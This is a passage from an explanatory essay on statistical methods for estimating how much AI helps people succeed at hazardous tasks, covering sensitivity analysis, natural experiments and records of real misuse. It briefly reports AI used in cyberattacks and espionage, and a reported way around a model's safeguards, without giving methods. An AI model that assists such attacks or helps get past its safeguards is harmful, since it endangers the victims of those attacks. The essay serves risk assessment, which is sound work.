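Collecting more pairs of the same kind would raise the tolerable Γ only to about 3.1, the ratio of 638 to 206. Lee, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *A Powerful Approach to the Study of Moderate Effect Modification*, describe a similar limit called design sensitivity, defined for a study with a real effect and no hidden bias. Comparing people whose exposure differs sharply can raise this limit. Lee and colleagues matched 470 very inactive adults with 470 active ones in their study of exercise and survival. A study of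 uplift might compare heavy AI users with non-users. But VanderWeele and colleagues warn that groups with very different exposure probably also differ more in hidden traits.

The traditional version of Rosenbaum's method tests whether AI made no difference to anyone. Fogarty adapts it to test the average effect, which matters if AI helps some people and misleads others. When each user is matched to several non-users, a version that is always valid for testing the average effect is more cautious than necessary if AI affects nobody.

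### Worst-case bounds

Bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski need no assumption about hidden traits. Of the site's users, 24.6% succeeded with AI. Without AI, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so the effect on users lies between 24.6 − 100 = −75.4 percentage points and 24.6 − 0 = +24.6 points. The range is always 100 points wide, however many people the records cover.

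Analysts can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Users' success without AI | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −75.4 to +24.6 points |
| AI never causes anyone to fail | 0% to 24.6% | 0 to +24.6 points |
| Without AI, users would do at least as well as matched non-users | 10.0% to 24.6% | 0 to +14.6 points |
| Without AI, users would do at most twice as well as matched non-users | 10.0% to 20.0% | +4.6 to +14.6 points |

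The true effect, 8.2 points, is inside every range because all three assumptions hold in this example. They could easily fail elsewhere. For example, AI can give wrong advice that makes a capable person fail. And if skilled people avoid AI, users may have done worse without it than matched non-users did, so the true effect could be larger than the upper limit of 14.6 points.

The last assumption directly limits how users and non-users would compare without AI. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a sensitivity analysis that builds on such comparisons and grew out of worst-case bounds. This analysis is useful for studying uplift because people who run a course or contest can discuss its assumption. They may have no opinion about a Γ of 6, but they may have some idea whether the students who chose AI would have been twice as successful as their classmates even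 without it.

### Hidden traits in a regression

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a sensitivity analysis for linear regression that measures a hidden trait by how much variation it explains. The size of the bias is

√(R²ᵧ × R²ₐ / (1 − R²ₐ)) × sᵧ / sₐ.

Here R²ₐ is the share of the variation in AI use that the hidden trait explains after adjusting for recorded covariates. R²ᵧ is the share of the variation in success that it explains after adjusting for both the covariates and AI use. The terms sᵧ and sₐ are the standard deviations of success and AI use after the same respective adjustments.

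On the practice site, motivation explains about 15% of the remaining variation in AI use and 6% of the remaining variation in success. With sᵧ = 0.33 and sₐ = 0.46, the bias is about 7 points. Adding motivation to the regression would reduce the estimated effect from 13.0 points to 5.6, close to the true average effect on everyone of 5.3 points.

A hidden trait would have to explain about 17% of the remaining variation in both AI use and success to reduce the estimate to zero. Researchers often report this figure as a robustness value. As with the E-value, a weaker trait can still cause a large error. For example, accounting for motivation removes more than half of the estimate.

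### Comparing hidden traits with recorded ones

Few people have an intuition for whether 17% is a lot, so analysts often use recorded covariates as benchmarks. VanderWeele and Ding suggest comparing the E-value with how much each recorded covariate could have changed the estimate if the study had left it out. On the practice site, experience is 2.25 times as common among users and makes success up to 3.5 times as likely. A hidden trait with equally strong links to use and success could inflate the ratio by a factor of up to 1.66, and correcting for that would lower the estimate from 2.46 to about 1.5. The benchmark correctly shows here that the true ratio may be much lower than the estimate.

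Using experience to gauge how much bias a hidden trait could cause works here because experience is almost as important as motivation. Suppose instead that the site had recorded only a weak predictor, such as age, that explains 1% of the variation in both AI use and success. A hidden trait of the same strength would cause a bias of only about 0.7 points. Even one that explained three times as much of each would bias the estimate by only about 2 points, so the result would look robust only because the records were poor.

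On the practice site, AI use and experience together explain only about 10% of the variation in success. The rest comes from luck and hidden traits, and we can't tell from the records how much comes from each. So a weak benchmark isn't evidence that the hidden traits are weak too.

Measures of explained variation can be especially misleading when success is rare. Suppose that half of a group has a trait that makes success ten times as likely, and that 1% of the whole group succeeds. The trait explains only about 0.7% of the variation in success, because nearly everyone fails with or without it. Someone looking for strong predictors of a hazardous outcome could dismiss the trait as trivial. Comparing risk ratios is better for rare outcomes.

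VanderWeele and Mathur also recommend consulting earlier studies that measured the missing trait, although the trait's associations may differ in another population or after adjusting for other covariates. Analysts can also measure how closely they matched users and non-users on the traits they did record. Chen and colleagues calculate a "residual sensitivity value", the Γ that corresponds to differences in recorded covariates that matching failed to remove. Analysts can build this value into the later analysis, but it doesn't account for traits that nobody recorded, for which Γ could be arbitrarily large.

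### Outcomes that AI could not have affected

A placebo test uses an outcome that the treatment can't have changed, which researchers call a negative control. The suspected hidden trait should affect this outcome. On the practice site, a good choice would be whether people finished or abandoned an exercise before the AI assistant existed.

Earlier we supposed that 80% of highly motivated people finished such an exercise, compared with 20% of the others. Then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of users would have finished it, compared with 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% of matched non-users. This 24-point gap would show that matching on experience had left a large difference between the groups.

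Epidemiologists have used the same idea to detect bias from smoking in studies that could not adjust for it. *A reevaluation of selected mortality risks in the updated NCI/NIOSH acrylonitrile cohort* examined whether acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, was linked to lung cancer among factory workers. As a negative control, it used deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes. Overall, exposed workers had slightly more of these deaths than unexposed workers, which suggested that smoking had inflated the lung cancer figures a little. The ratios for most exposure levels were between 1.04 and 1.19, but one was 0.78, so the bias did not seem to have the same direction at every level.

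The gap in a negative control can differ in size from the bias in the uplift estimate. On the practice site, the gap on the old exercise is 24 points, while the bias is 6.4 points. Subtracting the gap from the uplift estimate would remove the bias only if motivation affected both exercises by the same number of points.

Finding no gap between users and non-users in old results is only weak reassurance, because those results don't reflect recent changes in motivation and a small sample may miss a real difference. The analyst also has to choose whether to use each record for matching or for testing. If the analyst matches people on whether they finished the old exercise, the two groups will automatically agree on it, so it can no longer serve as a test.

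### Which error costs more?

Most sensitivity analyses test whether an apparent effect could really be zero. This suits medicine, where people worry about approving a useless drug. In assessments of danger, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. Lowering an uplift estimate to allow for users being more motivated than non-users makes the model look safer, though a statistician may consider the adjustment cautious.

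Analysts should therefore also ask how much uplift a hidden trait could conceal. When the observed ratio is below 1, Ding and VanderWeele multiply it by B to get an upper limit on the true ratio. In the earlier example where skilled people avoided AI, users succeeded 6% of the time and non-users 8%, a ratio of 0.75. Skill was 3 times as common among non-users and made success 6 times as likely, so B is again 2.25. The true ratio could be as high as 0.75 × 2.25 = 1.69, and in this example it was 1.5.

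How much evidence a developer needs before restricting a model depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Restricting a model needlessly does some harm, for example by depriving security testers and biologists of a useful tool. Suppose that missing dangerous uplift would do 20 times as much harm. Restricting the model is then worthwhile if the chance of dangerous uplift is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the difference in harm were smaller, the developer would need more evidence.

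An E-value can't give this probability because it is only a threshold. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold, which requires the analyst to state in advance how strong confounding is likely to be. For example, suppose an analyst of the practice site believes hidden traits multiply the ratio by about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.3. If we ignore sampling error and assume the logarithm of this factor follows a bell curve, there is about a 2% chance that AI gives no benefit.

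If the developer has promised to act when AI doubles the chance of success, the central estimate of 2.46 / 1.3 = 1.9 is just below the threshold. But there is a 43% chance that the true ratio is above 2, and a developer who considers a missed danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm needs only a 5% chance to justify acting. Acting here would be a false alarm, since the true ratio is 1.5, and such a developer has to accept many of these. The 43% depends on the analyst's beliefs about confounding, so the calculation is worth repeating with other plausible ranges.

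### When a study finds no uplift

A result that is not statistically significant may still be compatible with a large effect. *Reforming Statistics* (Greenland, 2026) discusses a 2017 study of autism and antidepressant use in pregnancy. One adjustment gave a hazard ratio of 1.59 (interval 1.17 to 2.17). Another gave almost the same ratio, 1.61, but a wider interval (0.997 to 2.59). Because the second interval just included 1, the study concluded that there was no association. The data did not show that the drugs cause autism, but they also did not support the claim that there was no association.

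A non-significant result isn't always evidence against an effect, even when the study had a good chance of detecting it. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a certain uplift, that uplift is 2.8 standard errors above zero. An estimate 1.9 standard errors above zero just misses significance, but it is closer to the suspected uplift than to zero, and it is about four times as likely if the uplift is real as if there is none. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), a post on the Error Statistics blog, accepts that such cases occur but argues that a non-significant result can still support an upper limit, because one can infer that the effect is smaller than any the study would very probably have detected.

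For observational data, the upper limit on AI's effect must allow for hidden traits as well as chance. Suppose that users and matched non-users succeed equally often, with a 95% interval for the ratio of their success rates from 0.8 to 1.25. If a hidden trait that halves the chance of success could be twice as common among users, the bias factor B is 4/3, and multiplying by it raises the upper limit from 1.25 to 1.67. The study therefore hasn't ruled out that AI makes success two-thirds more likely.

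## Can changes in access take the place of random assignment?

Sensitivity analysis can show how much a hidden trait might bias an estimate, but it can't remove the bias. An outside event can sometimes help remove it by giving people AI access or taking it away for reasons unrelated to their skill or motivation. For example, a company may launch a model in one country before another, a server may fail, or a government may block a chatbot. When researchers use such an event in place of random assignment, they call it a natural experiment.

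The analyst then has to assume that nothing else affecting success changed along with access, rather than that users and similar non-users would have done equally well without AI. The new assumption is much easier to believe for some changes in access than for others.

### Before and after a release date

The simplest design compares outcomes before and after AI becomes available, assuming that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. Luu and Samuel (2025) used this design in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* to ask whether cybercrime rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

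They analysed two sets of reports. AbuseIPDB is a website where network administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks, spam and other abuse. It publishes only the latest 30 days, so Luu and Samuel recovered older figures from a web archive and collected about 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and supplied 281,115 of them from January 2021 to October 2023. Luu and Samuel fitted the same model, an interrupted time series, to the weekly counts from each site:

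Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × Timeₜ + β₂ × Interventionₜ + β₃ × Time after interventionₜ + εₜ.

Yₜ is the number of reports in week t, and Time counts the weeks since the data began. Intervention is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, β₃ is the change in trend afterwards, and εₜ is random error.

| Estimate (95% interval) | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
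|---|---|---|
| Weekly trend before release, β₁ | +14,110 (−454 to +28,700) | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.2) |
| Jump at release, β₂ | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change in weekly trend, β₃ | −16,670 (−35,300 to +1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |

The jumps are about 24% for malicious addresses and 76% for scams, compared with the level the earlier trend predicts for the end of November. Luu and Samuel then repeated the analysis with models in which one week's count can depend on the previous week's. Both jumps remained statistically significant, but the intervals widened. When the model also included Bitcoin's price, the jump for scams was 700 reports a week, with an interval from 58 to 1,342.

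Reports were clearly above their earlier trend after the release, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT was the reason. There is only one release date, so β₂ also includes the effects of anything else that changed around then. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, less than three weeks before the release. Its collapse left many people with losses and gave scammers new stories to tell. Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin accounts for only part of that.

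Luu and Samuel did not use a control series, though they say one would rule out some other explanations. A kind of attack that chatbots can't help with would be a good choice (a negative control). If reports of those attacks had also jumped, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause. Running the model with dozens of other dates would also show how often such jumps occur without a chatbot release.

Changes in reporting are another possible cause. If a few large networks start sending reports to AbuseIPDB automatically, the count rises even if the number of attacks stays the same. In the scam data, the weekly counts implied by the fitted model add up to only about 163,000, so the regression seems to have left out many of the 281,115 reports or counted them differently.

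The timing of the jump is also hard to explain. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had just over a million users in its first week. A jump of 1.12 million would mean about one extra malicious address a week for each of those users, nearly all of whom were presumably harmless. If AI helped criminals, we would expect the effect to grow as more of them learned to use it. The trend in scam reports did become steeper, but the trend in malicious addresses flattened. The statistical model could also show a rise that began some months later as a jump at the release, because it allows a jump only on that date.

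Even a real increase would not measure uplift as a change in a person's chance of success, because the counts don't show how many people attempted an attack, how many succeeded or which of them used AI.

Waiting until more people use AI can make its effect harder to separate from those of other changes. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used control communities and placebo dates, but its main analysis period ended six months after ChatGPT's launch, before use had become widespread. By 2024–25, search engines were answering questions on the results page, which gave people less reason to visit Reddit, but were also displaying Reddit threads more prominently, which sent more people there. The paper therefore does not attribute its later result to ChatGPT.

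### Adding a control group

A difference-in-differences design takes the change in a group whose access changed and subtracts the change in a group whose access stayed the same. Suppose the hacking practice site launches an AI assistant in one region, where the success rate rises from 5% to 10%. Over the same months, the success rate rises from 20% to 24% in a region without the assistant. The estimated effect is (10 − 5) − (24 − 20) = 1 percentage point.

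Hidden differences between the regions do not bias the estimate if their effect on success is constant, because they cancel out. The design instead assumes parallel trends, meaning that success in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the launch. In this example, the estimate depends on whether that means the same number of percentage points or the same proportion. Success in the second region grew by a fifth. If the first region would also have grown by a fifth, it would have reached 6% without AI, and the effect is 4 percentage points. Assuming equal growth in percentage points gives an effect of 1 point. The choice matters less when the groups start from similar success rates.

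Staged launches suit this design. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied Change.org, a petition website that gave people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia got it. Before the launch, petitions in all four countries followed similar trends. Corpus and colleagues estimate that more than half of the petitions that people with access to the tool wrote during those weeks were AI-generated.

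Access made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to be better written and more persuasive. Yet the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3). Better writing did not bring more success here, so the scores that uplift studies give to written plans may not show whether people would succeed.

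With only one control country, anything unusual there can distort the result. Australia held a national referendum in the second week of the comparison, which might have changed how people responded to petitions. Corpus and colleagues got similar results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison, so the referendum is less likely to explain the result. They also found no sign that the tool changed the number of writers, and people who wrote petitions both before and after the launch did no better with access.

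A launch is a weaker substitute for random assignment when the company gives unusual people access first. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) describes the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Early access seems to have gone mainly to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to volunteers who maintained popular projects. Even without Copilot, their output could easily have followed a different trend from that of ordinary programmers.

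The same problem arises when people choose their own starting dates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares each developer's monthly output before and after they adopted AI, and subtracts the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. This removes lasting differences in skill. But if people adopt AI just as they begin a demanding project, the project's effect on their output will look like an effect of AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the dates when firms' contracts came up for review, since those reviews prompted some firms to adopt Copilot. It warns that the usual regression can be biased when groups gain access at different times and the effect varies, so it uses an estimator designed for that situation.

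### National blocks

Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for four weeks from 31 March 2023. A block like this cuts off both keen and reluctant users, and researchers can compare them with people in neighbouring countries. To do so, researchers have to assume that no other change affected only one of the countries.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During Italy's block on ChatGPT, the Italians' productivity, measured by new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% relative to users in the other two countries. The drop was largest among less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same block but found that less experienced developers' output rose in quantity and quality.

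Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the days just before and after the block began, while Bonabi and colleagues covered all four weeks of it. A sudden loss of access can have temporary effects, such as time spent looking for a replacement. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found fewer software releases on the first two business days and a quick recovery afterwards. The longer window is more relevant to lasting uplift, but it leaves more time for other events to affect the results.

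One of Bonabi and colleagues' results suggests that something else did change. After Italians regained access, their code reviews and discussions were 9.6% higher, relative to the other countries, than in the weeks before the block. Bonabi and colleagues attribute this to the return of ChatGPT, but Italians also had ChatGPT before the block. If nothing but access had changed, the difference would be about zero. Perhaps the news coverage brought ChatGPT new users, or the countries' trends were not parallel.

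In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied the same block with a closer control group. They compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company affected both groups. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts, and their reports showed fewer signs of AI use. Checking that AI use fell is valuable because people can often get round a block.

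### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A cleaner interruption came in 2026, though it can be used to measure the advantage of one model over another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control order three days later forced the company to disable Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for all customers, while its other models stayed available. Access returned on 1 July.

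*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used the weaker Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of the Fable 5 users' proposed code changes that entered a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher while Fable 5 was available than while it was suspended, relative to the same difference among the Opus 4.8 users (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

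As a placebo test, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 existed. Nobody had the model in either period, so the true difference should be zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with parallel trends but larger than the estimated effect of the model. The design can therefore rule out a large gain in this outcome but can't distinguish a small gain from no gain.

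The outcome also left little room for improvement. Before the release, projects had already accepted about 93% of these developers' changes within a week, and in a sample that Hua examined, 95% of the changes had been approved by the developers who wrote them. A stronger model might have saved time or produced better code without affecting this measure. A task that most people fail would be more informative about uplift.

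Hua also shows that simply comparing users can mislead. In a later sample, the rate at which projects accepted changes was 2.6 points higher for changes made with Opus 4.8, the weaker model, than for those made with Fable 5. Comparing only changes by the same developer in the same project reduced this gap to 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of Opus 4.8's apparent advantage came from differences in who used each model and on which projects.

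This suspension would be a worse natural experiment for studying misuse. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because of a reported way around the model's safeguards. If governments suspend models when misuse seems to be rising, misuse may fall afterwards because the rise was temporary or because the police acted at the same time.

### Outages

An outage cuts off all users at a time none of them chose. The analyst assumes that its timing is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, compares share trading in each five-minute interval of 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

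SMU, a university in Singapore, reports that its researchers studied eight major outages in 2023 and found that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell to about 6% below average. SMU later reported a fall of about 10%. The researchers checked the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same times. But heavy demand can cause outages, so they may be more common on busy days.

Trading volume responds to an outage within minutes, but most hazardous tasks take much longer. Someone who loses a chatbot for two hours during an eight-week project can wait for it to return, so seeing no change in who finishes would be almost no evidence about the effect of having AI throughout. Outages are more useful for studying short exercises with a deadline, such as those in a hacking contest.

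### Eligibility cut-offs

Some programmes give access only to people above a certain score, which makes it possible to use a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the practice site offers a free AI assistant to members with at least 1,000 points. Members with 995 points and members with 1,005 should be almost equally skilled and motivated, so a jump in success at the cut-off estimates the effect of access. This assumes that success would not jump at 1,000 points without the assistant.

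The assumption fails if another benefit, such as private coaching, begins at the same score, or if people can raise their scores to reach the cut-off. If 300 members have between 990 and 999 points and 500 have between 1,000 and 1,009, the most motivated members have probably done this. The site can avoid this problem by using scores from before it announced the offer. Even then, the result applies only to people with about 1,000 points, so it is weak evidence of how AI assistance would affect complete beginners.

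### From access to use

All these events change access, but many people with access don't use AI. An instrumental-variable analysis converts the effect of access into an effect of use. The event is the instrument, and the estimate is

effect of use = change in success / change in AI use.

Suppose an event raises AI use from 20% to 60% and success from 10% to 12%. If nobody stops using AI because of the event, 20% of people use AI either way, 40% never use it, and 40% start because of the event. Only this last group can cause the change in success. Their success rate must rise by 2 / 0.40 = 5 percentage points to raise the overall rate by 2 points.

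The calculation requires that the event affect success only through AI use. Suppose publicity around the launch also led people to practise, raising success by 1 point whether or not they used AI. AI then accounts for only 1 of the 2 points, and its true effect is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 points, half the estimate. Dividing by a small change in use magnifies any such error. The calculation also fails if the event makes some people stop using AI, for example because new users slow the service down.

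An instrument can give a correct estimate when matching does not. In the earlier example of a prize draw for an AI subscription, AI had no effect, but matching on the draw made it seem to raise the success rate by 5.6 percentage points. Winners and non-winners both succeeded 20% of the time, while 90% of winners and 10% of non-winners used AI. Using the draw as an instrument means dividing the difference in success rates, which is zero, by the 80-point difference in use, and this gives the correct effect of zero.

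Changes in access give less precise estimates when they alter only some people's use of AI. Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 12% requires about 3,800 people in each group at the usual 80% power. If everyone in one group used AI and nobody in the other did, a 5-point effect would raise success from 10% to 15%, and about 680 people per group would be enough.

Hua made the same conversion for Fable 5. The share of code changes that developers made with the model was 54 percentage points higher when it was available, so the conversion raised the estimate from 1.4 to about 2.7 points for each change made with it. The interval also widened, to between −2.6 and +8.0. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that gave randomly selected customer-service staff access to an AI assistant. The estimated effects of using it were about four times the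 effects of having access, because many staff with access rarely used it.

### Why determined offenders may be missing

The 5 points in the example are the effect on people who use AI because of the event, whom economists call compliers. The estimate doesn't cover the 20% who would have used AI anyway, because the event did not change what they did.

Determined offenders may well be among the 20% who would use AI anyway, because they are more likely to pay for access, disguise their location or download a model that no company can switch off. Suppose AI raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points for this group and by 5 points for the 40% who start using it because of the event. The average effect on all users is then (20 × 30 + 40 × 5) / 60 = 13.3 points, but the instrumental-variable estimate is still 5.

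Even people with modest motives get around restrictions on access to AI. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to detect ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of scientific papers. They estimate that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of new papers by August 2023, and that use was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it, such as China. Scientists there may have needed more help with English, so Bao and colleagues also compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. The blocks may have deterred some people, but many scientists still used ChatGPT for help with their writing.

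Whether this matters depends on the decision. If a government wants to know what a block would achieve, the people whose use would change are the right group to study, since a block can't reduce the success of those who evade it. But an estimate from that group could be far too low for a developer that wants to know how much its model already helps the most dangerous users.

### Random encouragement

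Providers can create an event instead of waiting for one by encouraging a random half of people to use AI, while leaving everyone free to use it or not. This avoids the problem that METR ran into, because nobody has to promise to work without AI. The tasks should be harmless practice exercises.

The hacking practice site could run such a study with an AI company. Before a new exercise opens, it would give a random half of its members free AI credits and a short lesson on using the assistant. The other half would get an unrelated message of the same length as the lesson. The site would record AI use in both groups and count every member's result, including members who never attempt the exercise. If 60% of the encouraged group and 40% of the other group use AI, and 22% and 20% succeed, the estimated effect on members who used AI because of the encouragement is 2 / 0.20 = 10 percentage points.

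The lesson must not teach anything else that helps with the exercise, and the offer must not make people try harder. Giving the other half a reward of equal value would reduce the risk of a difference in effort. Members may also share their credits or what they learn from AI, which would hide part of the effect.

The study would need about 6,500 people in each half to detect the rise from 20% to 22%. If stronger encouragement raised use by 40 points instead of 20, the same 10-point effect would raise success to 24%, and about 1,700 people in each half would be enough. In a similar workplace experiment, described in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Microsoft randomly assigned access to its Copilot assistant among employees of many firms. Over 90% of those with access tried it, but many did not use it regularly, and some people in the control group obtained it anyway. The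 paper therefore also estimates the effect on those whose regular use depended on being given access.

The provider can describe the compliers as a group, even though it can't identify them individually. Suppose half of the members are beginners, and encouragement raises AI use by 30 points among them and by 10 points among experienced members. Beginners then make up 15 of every 20 compliers, or 75%. The provider could apply the same calculation to earlier exercise results or to answers about motivation, to see how closely the compliers resemble the people it worries about.

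Encouragement becomes less useful as AI use spreads. If 95% of members already use AI, even an offer that everyone accepted could raise use by only 5 percentage points. If AI then raised the new users' success rate by 10 points, overall success would rise by only half a point. The site could instead pay a random half of its members to try the exercise without AI, but METR's experience suggests that the people who rely on AI most would turn the money down.

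## What do records of real misuse show?

Records of real misuse come from AI companies, security firms and researchers who follow criminals online. They cover people who set out to break the law or cause harm, whom no randomised trial can recruit. To estimate from these records how much AI helps people succeed, an analyst needs to know who is in the sample, who they are compared with, what counts as success, and which unrecorded traits could explain the result. Most published records are good evidence of what people use AI for, but weak evidence of how much it helps, because they cover only AI users and don't include how many of them succeeded.

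### Accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because there was enough detail to classify them under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They summarised what each user had done and found 13,873 uses of ATT&CK techniques in the summaries.

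They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the user poses (including technical skill), the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply their parts instead, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Adding the parts keeps visible the cases that multiplying would hide, such as a person who built working malware but had no known victim, or one who produced a dangerous tool by accident. The drawback, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

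The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is making sophisticated operations easier. The 23-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 7 percentage points if the accounts divide evenly between the two halves.

A change in which accounts Anthropic catches is a more plausible explanation, and Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed. Suppose that each half-year has 1,000 low-risk misusers and 500 higher-risk ones. If the company catches 30% of both groups, 150 of the 450 banned accounts (33%) are higher-risk. If it later catches 75% of the higher-risk group and still 30% of the others, 375 of the 675 banned accounts (56%) are higher-risk. The share rises as much as it did in the real data, although nobody's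 behaviour has changed. Selecting only accounts with detailed records could have a similar effect if people who gave more of their work to AI also left fuller records.

Guru and colleagues also found that users in the second half asked for somewhat less help with preparation and more with live operations. This fits their interpretation, but it comes from the same accounts, and the shift could also appear if the company got better at spotting live operations.

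### Why the risk score does not measure uplift

The score includes a judgement of what the model contributed, but uplift also depends on what the user would have achieved without the model.

Suppose an expert has AI carry out most of an attack they could have completed by hand, and their chance of success rises from 60% to 62%. A beginner asks a few questions, and the answers raise their chance from 1% to 15%. The expert's account would probably score higher on skill, on the model's contribution and on impact, even though the uplift is 2 percentage points for the expert and 14 for the beginner.

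The study doesn't include non-users, so it can't show how often similar people succeed without AI, and it doesn't report how many of the users' attacks worked. With both figures missing, the worst-case range for AI's effect on users' success rate runs from −100 to +100 percentage points, twice as wide as the range for the hacking practice site.

Following up banned users would not be enough, because a ban interrupts the AI use that the analyst wants to study. Some users would give up and others would switch to another company's model. The bans are also a poor natural experiment, because Anthropic imposes them in response to what users are doing.

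In one case, we know the attackers succeeded. A suspected state-sponsored espionage group, which received the maximum score of 100, broke into government systems in several countries, using AI for much of the work. But a state-backed group might have managed many of these break-ins without AI.

Guru and colleagues also compared users' technical skill with the rest of their score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest. They conclude that the people who get the most uplift are not necessarily more skilled than others. The correlation can't show whether this is true, because the rest of the score doesn't measure uplift. The correlation is also positive, so more skilled users tended to score slightly higher on the rest.

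The correlation might be different among people whom Anthropic didn't catch. Suppose that half of skilled misusers and half of unskilled ones rely heavily on AI, so skill and reliance are unrelated. Anthropic catches half of the unskilled misusers, whether or not they rely heavily on AI. Skilled misusers are more careful, so it catches half of those who rely heavily on AI but only a tenth of the rest. Among banned accounts, 83% of skilled users then rely heavily on AI, compared with 50% of unskilled users, and this difference exists only because of who got caught.

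The strongest marker of a high score was using AI to move through a network that the attacker had already entered. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Attackers who had already got that far may have been unusually capable before they asked for help, so the higher scores could partly reflect their own abilities.

### What criminals tell one another

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, studied a different group, people who discuss cybercrime on open forums. They searched more than 100 million posts and chat messages, covering over 15 years, for words related to AI and found 97,895 relevant discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025. Two of the researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads closely, and one read more than 20,000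 further discussions. They later extended the search to July 2026 and read another sample of 575 threads.

They found that AI had mostly helped people who could already program. These people knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes in the answers. Beginners got little out of it, partly because they could already download working attack programs from the forums. Criminals had most clearly adopted AI for work they had already automated, such as running spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

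During 2026, coding with AI became common on the forums, mostly for ordinary business programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Hughes and colleagues think AI mainly multiplies existing skill here, as it does in legitimate software work.

The sampling by Hughes and colleagues shows how much the choice of threads can change the findings. An AI classifier picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. These threads were longer and more detailed than the others, but the researchers say they would have been wholly misleading on their own. The 600 threads chosen at random or by topic contained other, much more common uses of AI. The classifier also labelled 106 threads as cases in which AI helped someone overcome a barrier. Those would have been the most relevant to uplift, but when the researchers read the threads,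 they found that the classifier's detailed labels were almost always wrong.

The study has no measured outcomes and no defined group of non-users. It relies on what people say about their own success. Sellers may exaggerate theirs, while people with a profitable method may keep quiet about it, so these reports can overstate or understate success. The study also draws on open forums, which leave out closed groups and state agencies.

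Hughes and colleagues reply that if beginners were making real gains, AI-based guides and tools would be on sale by now, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for methods that spread widely but weaker for a few people who succeed in private. AI may also reduce the need for a market, because a beginner who can get help directly from a chatbot has less reason to buy a guide. For example, when forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

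### How beginners can gain little and still matter

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) seems to contradict the forum study, because it claims that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its examples include a political hacker, several criminals working for money and a state espionage operator. Each attacked many victims in a campaign that, in Anthropic's view, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

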